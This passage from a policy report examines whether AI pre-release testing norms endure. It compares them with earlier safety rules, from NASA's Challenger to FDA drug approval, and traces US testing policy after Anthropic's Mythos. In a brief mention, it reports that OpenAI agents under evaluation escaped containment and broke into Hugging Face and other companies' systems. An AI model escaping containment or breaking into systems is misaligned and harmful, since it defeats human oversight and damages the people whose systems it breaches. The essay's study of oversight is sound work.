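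This dispute is partly about words, since Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form. By that standard, Tarnwick's promise is alive. But someone who wants testers to catch dangerous models before release will care more about what the promise still requires. The point about larger structures is reassuring in one respect, because the expectation that makers of dangerous products should check them first is much older than AI and will probably outlast any particular testing scheme. Details such as who does the checking and for how long are more easily lost.

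### When departures become normal

Once people have internalised a norm, they follow it out of habit, but they can also get into the habit of breaking one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against going ahead because they feared that below-freezing temperatures could cause the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, to fail. The shuttle launched anyway and broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells Vaughan's account, in which engineers had openly documented erosion of the seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle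 returned safely, people at NASA took it as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The schedule had already slipped several times, and the pressure to launch gradually shifted the burden of proof from showing that a flight was safe to showing that it was unsafe.

On Vaughan's account, competent people followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the launch was safe. They did not knowingly trade lives for the schedule. This is why the normalization of deviance is hard to tell apart from internalisation. In both, people have stopped debating and act from habit. The difference is whether the original standard still governs what people do, which an outsider can't easily see by watching a company complete its safety reviews without fuss.

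Barkett and colleagues apply four mechanisms from this literature to AI developers, including production pressure. Companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China, so a test that might delay a release starts to look like an obstacle. As at NASA, people who argue for caution then have to overcome those who argue for speed.

False assurance from prior success is the mechanism most relevant to fading attention. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release, the developer treats this as evidence that both the model and the tests were good. This makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time, even though the next model is more capable. When the public has stopped watching, uneventful releases may be the only feedback that a developer's managers get. A public failure can interrupt this process by undermining the record of success.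 Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident, which they present as evidence of danger, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Another mechanism is structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had got used to handling minor anomalies without systematically reporting or analysing them. In an AI company, safety researchers, product teams and leaders have different information and incentives, and testers may document a problem but have no authority to change the launch. The evidence for this is mainly that safety researchers have left several developers and complained publicly that products came before safety. That is suggestive, but people who leave in protest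 are not a representative sample of the staff.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator, whose managers overruled its own engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI, where developers define, run and enforce their own tests, and they think this mechanism is perhaps the most advanced of the four. AI never had strong independent oversight to lose, so "erosion" is an odd word for it, though UK AISI has been building some.

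This objection applies to the whole theory. People can only deviate from a standard that exists, and NASA had mature procedures to drift from, while AI developers are still writing theirs. Barkett and colleagues point out that a practice that would look deviant against a mature standard can become the standard. People could then internalise a weak norm. Testers who have never had more than four days with a model may come to regard four days as normal, and they would be following the norm as they learned it.

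Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual rather than empirical, and they measured nothing inside an AI company. They chose three disasters as their cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively. Such cases can show how drift works but not how often organisations under the same pressure correct themselves in time. They also cite a review of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found similar dynamics in every sector. This suggests that drift is common but does not show how often it ends in catastrophe.

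They also concede that AI developers are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that their evidence fits a more innocent explanation, in which a company that revises its safety policy may be learning rather than drifting. They propose a partial test. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, they should follow competitive events and the wording should become more permissive over time. The test is useful because anyone can apply it to published policies, but a rival's launch and a new safety finding often arrive in the same month, which can make it hard to tell which one prompted a revision.

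### Did the norm tip at Seoul?

AI testing came closest to a tipping point in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish policies on how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Four more companies joined later. In March 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It also noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung but didn't count them. Twelve is 60% of the twenty signatories, well past the rule of one-third, and the twelve included the companies that most people would have considered critical.

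However, the result depends heavily on the denominator. Finnemore and Sikkink count a norm's supporters as a share of all states, whether or not those states have shown interest. The twenty signatories were volunteers, so a share of them is weak evidence about the whole industry, and there is no agreed list of every company able to build a frontier model. None of the twelve was Chinese, although Chinese companies are among the leading makers of open-weight models.

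The timing is also ambiguous, because signatories had promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several of the policies date from that month. That looks more like companies meeting a deadline than spontaneous imitation, although peer pressure to meet a deadline is also a form of socialisation. The number of policies then stopped growing. METR's December 2025 edition included revised versions of several policies but still listed twelve.

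The condition about critical states may be stricter for AI than it was for land mines. Each country that gave up mines reduced the danger from its own minefields, whatever the United States did. With AI, a single capable model released without adequate tests could cause the harm that everyone else's tests were meant to prevent. A testing norm can therefore have the support of far more than a third of developers and still fail to prevent that harm.

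Even with a better denominator, passing a threshold would show only that a norm was spreading. In a cascade, governments and companies join partly for esteem and a sense of belonging, and signing a document brings both immediately. Most of the difficulty comes later, when a test result threatens a launch date. In METR's March 2025 count, all twelve policies provided for their own revision, while eight set conditions for halting a release. A company that joined because its peers did may also leave when they do. And people who have internalised a norm seldom announce that they intend to follow it, just as hospitals don't usually publish commitments to hand-washing.

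Showing that a norm has been internalised takes other evidence. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) describes several dimensions that scholars use to judge a norm, including its legal character, how far institutions have absorbed it, whether people comply, and concordance (roughly, how widely people accept it). For AI testing, the most telling sign would be that developers test releases that get little outside attention, such as minor updates, as carefully as flagship models. Another would be release schedules that include time for testing from the start, so that a manager who wants to skip it has to justify an exception.

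A testing profession would be another sign that the practice had become a norm. Its members would share training and standards, move between companies and government institutes, and risk their reputations if they approved a model after too little work. The practice would also have to survive events that discourage it, such as a new chief executive, a rival's surprise launch or a government hostile to regulation. To rule out the normalization of deviance, the tests would have to keep up with changes in the models, and developers could not treat a year without incidents as a reason to shorten them.

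Outsiders can check only some of this. People stop talking about testing when it has become routine, but also when companies have quietly stopped doing much of it. Outsiders could distinguish these cases if they had dated records of what testers did with each model, including the unimportant ones.

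## What happened to safety rules adopted after earlier disasters?

Some other industries have records good enough to show what became of the safety rules they adopted after disasters. Five American cases range from a precaution that fades within ten years to a law still in force after everyone who voted for it has died. One of them, flood insurance, is hardly a rule, since nearly all the homeowners who have it chose to buy it, but it shows how long a precaution lasts when little except memory of a disaster supports it.

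### Flood insurance

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so homeowners decide each year whether to pay for a separate policy under a federal programme. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2013, published in a journal in 2014), Gallagher used this decision to measure how long people take flood risk seriously after a flood. He matched the programme's policy records from 1990 to 2007 with 643 floods that the president declared disasters. He counted a community as flooded only if the government had paid to repair damage there.

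Gallagher's event study lines up all the flooded communities by the year of their flood and compares the number of flood insurance policies per person in each earlier and later year with the number in the year just before the flood. It adjusts for the lasting features of each community and for anything that affected the whole state in a given year. Gallagher assumed that, after these adjustments, chance determines which communities flood in a particular year. Purchases showed no trend before the floods, which supports the assumption. Price changes didn't distort the comparison either, because the government sets rates nationally and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded.

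Flood insurance policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, then shrank, and after nine years it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A town with 1,000 policies would have gained about 90 at the peak. When the same community flooded again, purchases rose and fell in the same way. Homeowners reacted about as strongly to less costly floods as to more costly ones.

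Some of the reaction came from news coverage. Communities that had not flooded, but shared a local television market with one that had, increased their purchases about a third as much as the flooded community did, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also responded just as much when the flooded community had a very different flood history, which suggests that they were reacting more to the coverage than to evidence about their own risk.

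Gallagher considered two main explanations for the decline in flood insurance purchases. Residents may forget the flood, or they may move away and be replaced by people who did not experience it. Purchases fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones, which suggests that migration contributed. But counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly, and he could not tell which policies lapsed because a house had been sold.

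Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities*, suggests that part of the rise may come from aid rules instead of from anything people learned, because people who receive federal disaster aid must maintain flood insurance. The rules can't explain the whole rise, since unflooded communities in the same television markets also bought more insurance. But if they explain some of it, the flood results reflect both memory and obligation, and the study can't separate the two effects.

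Legal requirements don't always have much effect. New buildings on flood plains with federally backed loans are supposed to have flood insurance, but Gallagher says the requirement is not widely enforced. He suggests offering people policies that last several years or renew automatically while they are still worried about floods. He is cautious about how much this would help, since most homeowners pay 30 to 40% more for insurance than their expected losses and some may buy too much cover after a flood. Too little cover seems to be the more common problem, though. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance.

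### Florida's building code

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 with winds of 165 miles an hour. It damaged or destroyed more than 125,000 homes, according to Claims Journal's *Fla. Building Codes, Revamped Since Andrew, Still Being Worked* (2007), which attributes the damage to outdated codes, shoddy construction and poor inspections as well as the wind. Building codes in Florida then varied by locality. The International Code Council, which writes model building codes and so has an interest in the subject, puts the insured losses due to poor enforcement in Miami-Dade County at $4 billion. The storm also put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource.

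Florida replaced its local building codes with a strict statewide one, which became law in 2001, nine years after Hurricane Andrew. Insurance may partly explain why support for reform lasted so long, because homeowners kept paying for Andrew through their premiums long after builders had repaired the damage. Insurers also had an interest in stronger houses, and they later used the code as a guide when setting rates.

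Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that a statewide building code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. Each extra dollar spent on construction saved about six dollars in losses, and the savings covered the extra cost in roughly eight years. The decade included the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, so a quieter one might have shown smaller savings. Even so, few safety rules have had their benefits measured so directly.

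Good results did not end the pressure to loosen Florida's building code. Czajkowski, Simmons and Done write in *Building for Disaster* that momentum for stronger codes ebbs as people forget what a major hurricane can do. In 2017 two Florida Senate bills proposed what looked like a simpler process for updating the code. FLASH, a group that campaigns for safer homes, argues in *The Case for Preserving Florida's Building Code System* (2017) that the bills would have blocked the regular adoption of new national standards and eventually returned Florida to its position before Hurricane Andrew.

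FLASH was a party to this dispute and may have exaggerated. Still, the bills would have left the code in force and changed only how it was updated to reflect new building science. This kind of weakening attracts far less notice than repeal because the code looks the same on paper for years. Florida kept its statewide code and issued new editions in 2020 and 2023.

The building code has some practical advantages over flood insurance. It applies to new homes, so existing homeowners do not have to pay for it, and builders can pass the cost to buyers as a small part of the price. Architects, builders and inspectors use the code on every new house and learn it as part of their jobs, which is how norms become internalised. Homeowners get stronger roof fastenings even if they have never heard of Hurricane Andrew.

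### Proof before sale for drugs

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, but not whether it was toxic. No law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against the product only because the name "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

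A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in June 1938, after the deaths, with a new requirement that companies give the FDA evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. But if the agency did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide led Congress to strengthen US drug law. Doctors in many countries prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept the drug off the market while she asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. When newspapers told her story in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mainly its prices and marketing. In October, Congress passed amendments that required the FDA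 to approve a drug before anyone could sell it and required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that it worked.

Thalidomide was unsafe but worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped it. The proposal for that requirement came from Kefauver's investigation, with thalidomide as the focusing event. Kingdon's theory would predict this mismatch between the rule and the disaster, but here it did little harm. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared since 1938 and removed about a thousand ineffective products from the market.

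The requirement to test drugs before sale has lasted partly because a company that skips the tests can't sell the drug. Officials don't have to notice the omission or bring a case, since the drug stays off the market until they approve it. Each new drug also needs testing and review, which keeps reviewers, trial specialists and company scientists in work. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), attributes much of the FDA's authority to its reputation among doctors, scientists and the public. Established companies probably benefit too, since approval reassures doctors and keeps out rivals who cannot afford the trials.

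Industry fees have also helped the drug rules last. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and the agency has committed to deadlines in return. The law that allows the fees expires every five years, but Congress has renewed it each time, most recently in 2022. If it lapsed, the agency would lose reviewers, and companies awaiting drug approvals would suffer almost immediately.

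The rule has lasted, but that doesn't show it is a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, with little benefit to patients. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested that they would die waiting for approval. The FDA later allowed some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on preliminary evidence, such as a change in a laboratory measurement, with further trials to follow. In 2018 Congress let some dying patients obtain drugs that the agency hadn't approved. These exceptions may have protected the rule from repeal by giving its most desperate critics some of what they wanted.

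### Nuclear power and its hostages

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but it frightened the public and made every other reactor owner look suspect. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, without a new law requiring it, electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

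About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the industry's best practice, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the chief executives, who meet every year. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how uncomfortable this can be for the head of a poorly run plant. The other executives care because another serious accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against all of them, which is what the book's title refers to.

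Peer pressure sometimes worked slowly. In 1987 federal regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. It then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988.

Insurance adds to the pressure on reactor owners to operate safely. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade can cost a company money before anything goes wrong. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of compensation after a serious accident at any plant, which means one company's carelessness can cost all the others money.

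The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, licenses reactors and can shut them down. Rees thought that INPO's influence depended partly on this threat, so INPO's record doesn't prove that an industry can police itself. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, but the regulator also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, so INPO's share of the improvement is unknown.

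Both bodies have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the federal inspectors had caught it. Secrecy may help managers speak frankly, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how demanding INPO's plant visits are, even though they can confirm that the visits continue.

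### The chemical standards that expired

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American officials worry that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal from one. Congress did not act until autumn 2006, when it put a short section on chemical security into a spending act. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Any site that held more than a set amount of 322 listed chemicals had to fill in a questionnaire, which DHS used to decide whether the site was high-risk. High-risk sites then wrote security plans to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Inspectors visited these sites.

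*Senate Report 113-263* (2014), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes the programme's achievements and problems. More than 48,000 sites had sent in questionnaires by August 2014, and about 4,000 counted as high-risk. Another 3,000 had reduced or changed their stocks of dangerous chemicals, many to escape regulation. But a 2011 internal memo had described unneeded equipment, poorly qualified staff and doubts about whether sites were in the right risk category, and inspections were behind schedule. In 2013 an explosion hit a site in West, Texas, that had never reported its chemicals to the department.

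The original law gave the programme only three years, so that Congress could assess it and consider other approaches. Instead, Congress kept extending it in spending bills, almost without changes. The committee complained that this left managers unable to plan and companies without a reason to invest. A law of December 2014 gave the programme four years, but CISA, the DHS agency in charge, lists three further extensions between January 2019 and July 2020 in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*, including one in the emergency relief act for the COVID-19 pandemic. The last extended the programme until July 2023.

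That month the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the authority for another two years. An objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), and the authority expired on 28 July. ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024) names Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky as the main obstacle then and six months later.

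Paul said that the programme burdened businesses, kept newcomers out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. A 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave some support to the claim of duplication. It found that six of the eight federal programmes it compared with the standards had some duplicate requirements, but it also found gaps that no programme covered. In a speech, Paul asked, "How did it work before the government got involved?" and answered that companies had to insure their plants.

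Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026, when GAO published another review, *Chemical Security*. In it, CISA officials say they can no longer inspect sites, require them to report their chemicals, or order them to fix weaknesses. When it ended, the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites and was checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS says the checks had identified 13 people on the list. The checks cost the agency about $500,000 a year, and companies can't run their own because they have no access to the list.

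The voluntary alternative has shrunk too. CISA expanded its free advice service for chemical sites after the programme ended, but in 2025 its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 and it stopped most of its site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA set up voluntary watchlist checks, but DHS disagreed, citing legal and practical difficulties. CISA hasn't formally assessed how much the lapse damaged security.

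The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* reports that 96% of companies in a January 2024 survey of the council's members supported bringing the programme back. A trade association's survey is not neutral evidence, but its bias would more often be against regulation. Companies that had already paid for fences and guards may also have wanted their competitors to have to do the same.

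### What separates the rules that lasted

| Case | Who must act | How often the rule is put to use | Who pays | Who can end it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood insurance | Each homeowner | Once a year, at renewal | The homeowner | The homeowner, by not renewing | Purchases rise after each flood, then fall back |
| Florida building code | Builders of new homes | Whenever someone builds | Builders, then buyers | The state legislature, by voting | In force and updated |
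| Drug approval | Companies with a new drug | Before each new drug goes on sale | Drug companies, with some public money | Congress, by voting | In force, with exceptions |
| INPO | Reactor owners | Plant visits about every two years | Reactor owners | Reactor owners, but at a cost in insurance | Active |
| Chemical standards | High-risk sites | Inspections about every two years | The sites, with public money for inspectors and vetting | Congress, by failing to renew | Expired in July 2023 |

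The clearest difference is whether a rule lapses when nobody acts. Flood insurance ends if a homeowner doesn't pay, and the chemical standards ended because the Senate didn't vote, while Florida's code and the drug law stay in force until a legislature votes to change them. The Senate procedures that let one member block the renewal of the chemical standards would also have made them hard to repeal if the law had been permanent. At least in the chemical case, this mattered more than popularity, since the standards ended even though a nearly unanimous House and most of the companies surveyed supported them.

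Rules with expiry dates can still last. Congress renewed the chemical standards repeatedly for more than a decade before they expired, and it has never let the drug-review fees lapse. The two programmes differ in who is harmed immediately if renewal fails. A drug company waiting for approval would lose sales, and its lobbyists would complain loudly. Chemical plants could keep operating after the standards expired, and their managers lost only a service they valued.

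All three surviving arrangements also control something companies want, so a company that avoids the rules has to give it up. A drug company needs approval to sell, a Florida builder needs a permit, and a reactor owner needs insurance. The chemical standards could penalise a site while they were in force, but most sites predated the programme and did not need its permission to stay open.

How often people use a rule seems to matter less than one might expect. Chemical inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, about as often as INPO's, and homeowners face their decision every year. Regular use probably helps when it creates jobs and habits around a rule, as in drug trials and building, but it does not help much when people can stop each time.

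Insurers cannot be relied on to fill the gap either, despite Senator Paul's suggestion. They help in nuclear power, but they use INPO's grades and have the backing of a federal regulator. In flood insurance, companies earn money on every policy they sell for the government, yet sales still fall back after each flood. Insurers seem to strengthen a rule when they can refuse cover to people who ignore it, or charge them more.

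### The rules nobody remembers

These lessons are tentative, partly because there are only five cases and partly because famous rules that survived are easier to find. Three of the five arrangements survive, but we can't infer from this how likely a typical rule is to last. The 1938 drug law has an agency that marks its anniversaries and historians who study it, and economists measure the benefits of Florida's code. If a state tightened its inspections after a factory fire in 1955 and let them lapse in 1961, nobody may have studied the records.

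Programmes that end also lose their records. Only a few years after the chemical standards ended, GAO tried to study inspections and violations under them and found that CISA no longer kept the data in a reliable form. The standards are unusually well documented for a failed rule, partly because the chemical industry and GAO kept asking about them. Rules with fewer supporters will be harder to trace, so a collection of historical examples probably makes rules look more durable than they are.

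Gallagher's flood study avoids most of this problem because he began with every flood that met a fixed definition, including hundreds that few people outside the area would remember. A similar study of safety rules would start with a list of disasters, find every rule that followed within a few years, and check what remained of each ten or twenty years later. Peters and Hogwood's count of federal organisations came close to this, but it tracked agencies rather than the rules they enforced.

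Until someone studies the forgotten rules, it is hard to know which features helped the others last. Some of the forgotten rules may also have had permanent legal authority, frequent use and support from insurers.

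## What did governments set up after Mythos, and how much of it remains?

Governments had already set up AI testing once, after ChatGPT, and Britain still had UK AISI from that effort. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on sharing safety test results lasted only until January 2025, but the Commerce Department's small testing centre survived as CAISI, and leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the United States therefore had officials who could test a model but no rule requiring developers to provide one.

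### From a licence to an invitation

In the weeks after the announcement, some officials wanted to go much further than Biden had. Kevin Hassett's plan to treat new models like new drugs was the most ambitious, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that other members of the administration floated restrictive licensing schemes. A licence would have kept a model off the market until officials approved it, a default that has helped the drug rules last. It would also have let a government with few qualified testers hold up every frontier release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that neither the government nor outside evaluators were ready to test models before release on a large scale, and they note that even people who favour regulation worried about how American companies would fare against China.

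The order that the White House drafted in May asked for much less, but it was still delayed and weakened. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over fears for American competitiveness. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that some industry officials wanted 14. The final version allowed 30. Opponents of a long review were strong from the start, and the cut came within two months of the Mythos announcement, while officials were still alarmed, so fading attention can't explain it.

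Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in private on 2 June. The order gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to design a review process. A developer can ask the government to assess a powerful model that is still in development. Officials then use a classified benchmark to measure the model's advanced cyber abilities. If the result passes the government's threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, designates the model a "covered frontier model".

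The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen the partners itself. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and under one clause the section cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The review period can last at most 30 days, so a developer that offers three is still taking part. Even 30 days contains only about 21 working days, roughly what several outside evaluators regard as the minimum for an independent evaluation. But the period ends when the model goes to partners, which may be weeks before it goes to the public. A review also needn't delay a developer much. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before any partner outside the testing groups received it, so a 30-day review could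 have taken place then without delaying the announcement.

The review is also limited to cyber abilities, although outside groups had examined whether Mythos Preview could help with weapons or lead to a loss of human control. The order's scope matches the shock that prompted it more closely than it matches the risks testers worry about.

Much of the rest of the order concerns software repair. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with volunteers from the AI industry and from operators of critical infrastructure, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. He also told CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. By Birkland's standard for learning from an event, the clearinghouse is the better response to Mythos, because the immediate danger in April came from unrepaired software.

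Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the order as voluntary in form but points to the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review window as significant new architecture. It also calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That is fair for the White House, but it rather overlooks CAISI, which already existed.

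The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the standing to catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes using research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, because they already do classified work for the Pentagon and do not depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the criteria for trusted partners to be published, since the order contains none. She admits that another assessor would add time and cost but thinks both are manageable. Time may be harder to manage than cost, because the extra assessment would have to fit inside the same 30 days.

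### The June bans

The bans on Mythos and on OpenAI's latest model began less than two weeks after the signing and lasted until the end of June. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials acted against Mythos because of a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common across many openly available models. Officials feared that OpenAI's model posed similar cyber risks.

It is unclear exactly which models the government banned. Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention only "Mythos" and OpenAI's latest model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few partners that same month, along with Claude Fable 5 for general use, so the ban could have covered the April model, its successor or both. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the legal authority for this kind of review as contested and don't identify a statute. The licensing clause in the June order did not help the companies, because it limits only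 what officials can do under that section and doesn't affect any other power the government may have had to stop a release.

The bans are the strongest evidence that the American government could change a release after Mythos. But they came before the new review process existed, and nobody published a test result that justified imposing or lifting them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point to reports of frequent personality clashes between Anthropic and the government, and suggest that passing such a review may depend on good relations at least as much as on safety.

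The June bans may have made voluntary testing harder to establish. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that if a developer found dangerous biological abilities in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell the administration. They seem right about the incentives, although OpenAI submitted a flagship model to the government within about two months.

### A framework that few people have read

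The departments met their deadline. An unnamed White House official confirmed at the beginning of August that the framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House then briefed selected technology companies on 4 August.

Reports differ on how much the companies already knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. The Croatian site tportal, citing the American outlet Axios, reported in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already sent comments on a draft. Both could be true if officials had not shared the final version. Semafor also expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which would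 mean that the order mostly put in writing what CAISI and other agencies were doing with willing companies.

The White House kept the framework's text private. Officials planned to share the criteria for covered models and the method for measuring cyber abilities only with developers and researchers who needed them. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. In early September, ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and right asking the White House to release the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the private briefings had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Those companies had to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose rules they hadn't seen.

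It is reasonable to keep some of this secret. If the government published the questions in a cyber benchmark, developers could train models to score as they liked, and attackers could learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous. Those risks justify hiding the test's contents, but they don't explain why the public can't know roughly which models qualify, how long reviews last, or how partners are selected. Leaving out open-source developers also raises a safety concern, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so testing before release matters more for those models than for any others.

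By 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and nothing obliged anyone to disclose the review results. The clearest public sign that a developer used the process is OpenAI's own statement that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the framework arrived only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The models involved were under evaluation or in internal use, so a review shortly before release could have come too late to prevent the break-ins.

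### A testing centre without a director

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly despite the alarm over Mythos. In April a new director lost the job within days, according to AP's November article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that Arvind Raman, head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would serve as acting director. He was still doing both jobs in November.

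The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of leading models. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told it to stop. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, but AP confirms that the reports stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Testing lost some of its value as a result, even if the tests continued. A month before the June article, the same trade publication had reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to unreleased models. So the centre could probably learn more than ever about new models just as it stopped publishing its findings.

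OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies may find a competent civilian tester easier to deal with than a security agency, and a government test can reassure customers. But most of the companies that had to follow the chemical security standards also supported them, and the standards ended anyway. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The June order provided no new money, and Trump gave the leading roles in the review to other agencies. BGR Group notes that the May draft left the Commerce Secretary, who oversees the centre, out of the consultation chain.

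In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying the news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to an unnamed senior Commerce official, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been April, the month of the Mythos announcement. An unnamed White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

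AP's account in November differs slightly. Two unnamed former officials said that staff at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal request is weaker than a transfer, and neither story names the officials involved. But the stories rely on different people and both describe a shift towards White House control, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It seems safe to conclude that the White House took more control of the centre that autumn, though exactly who gives its staff instructions is less certain.

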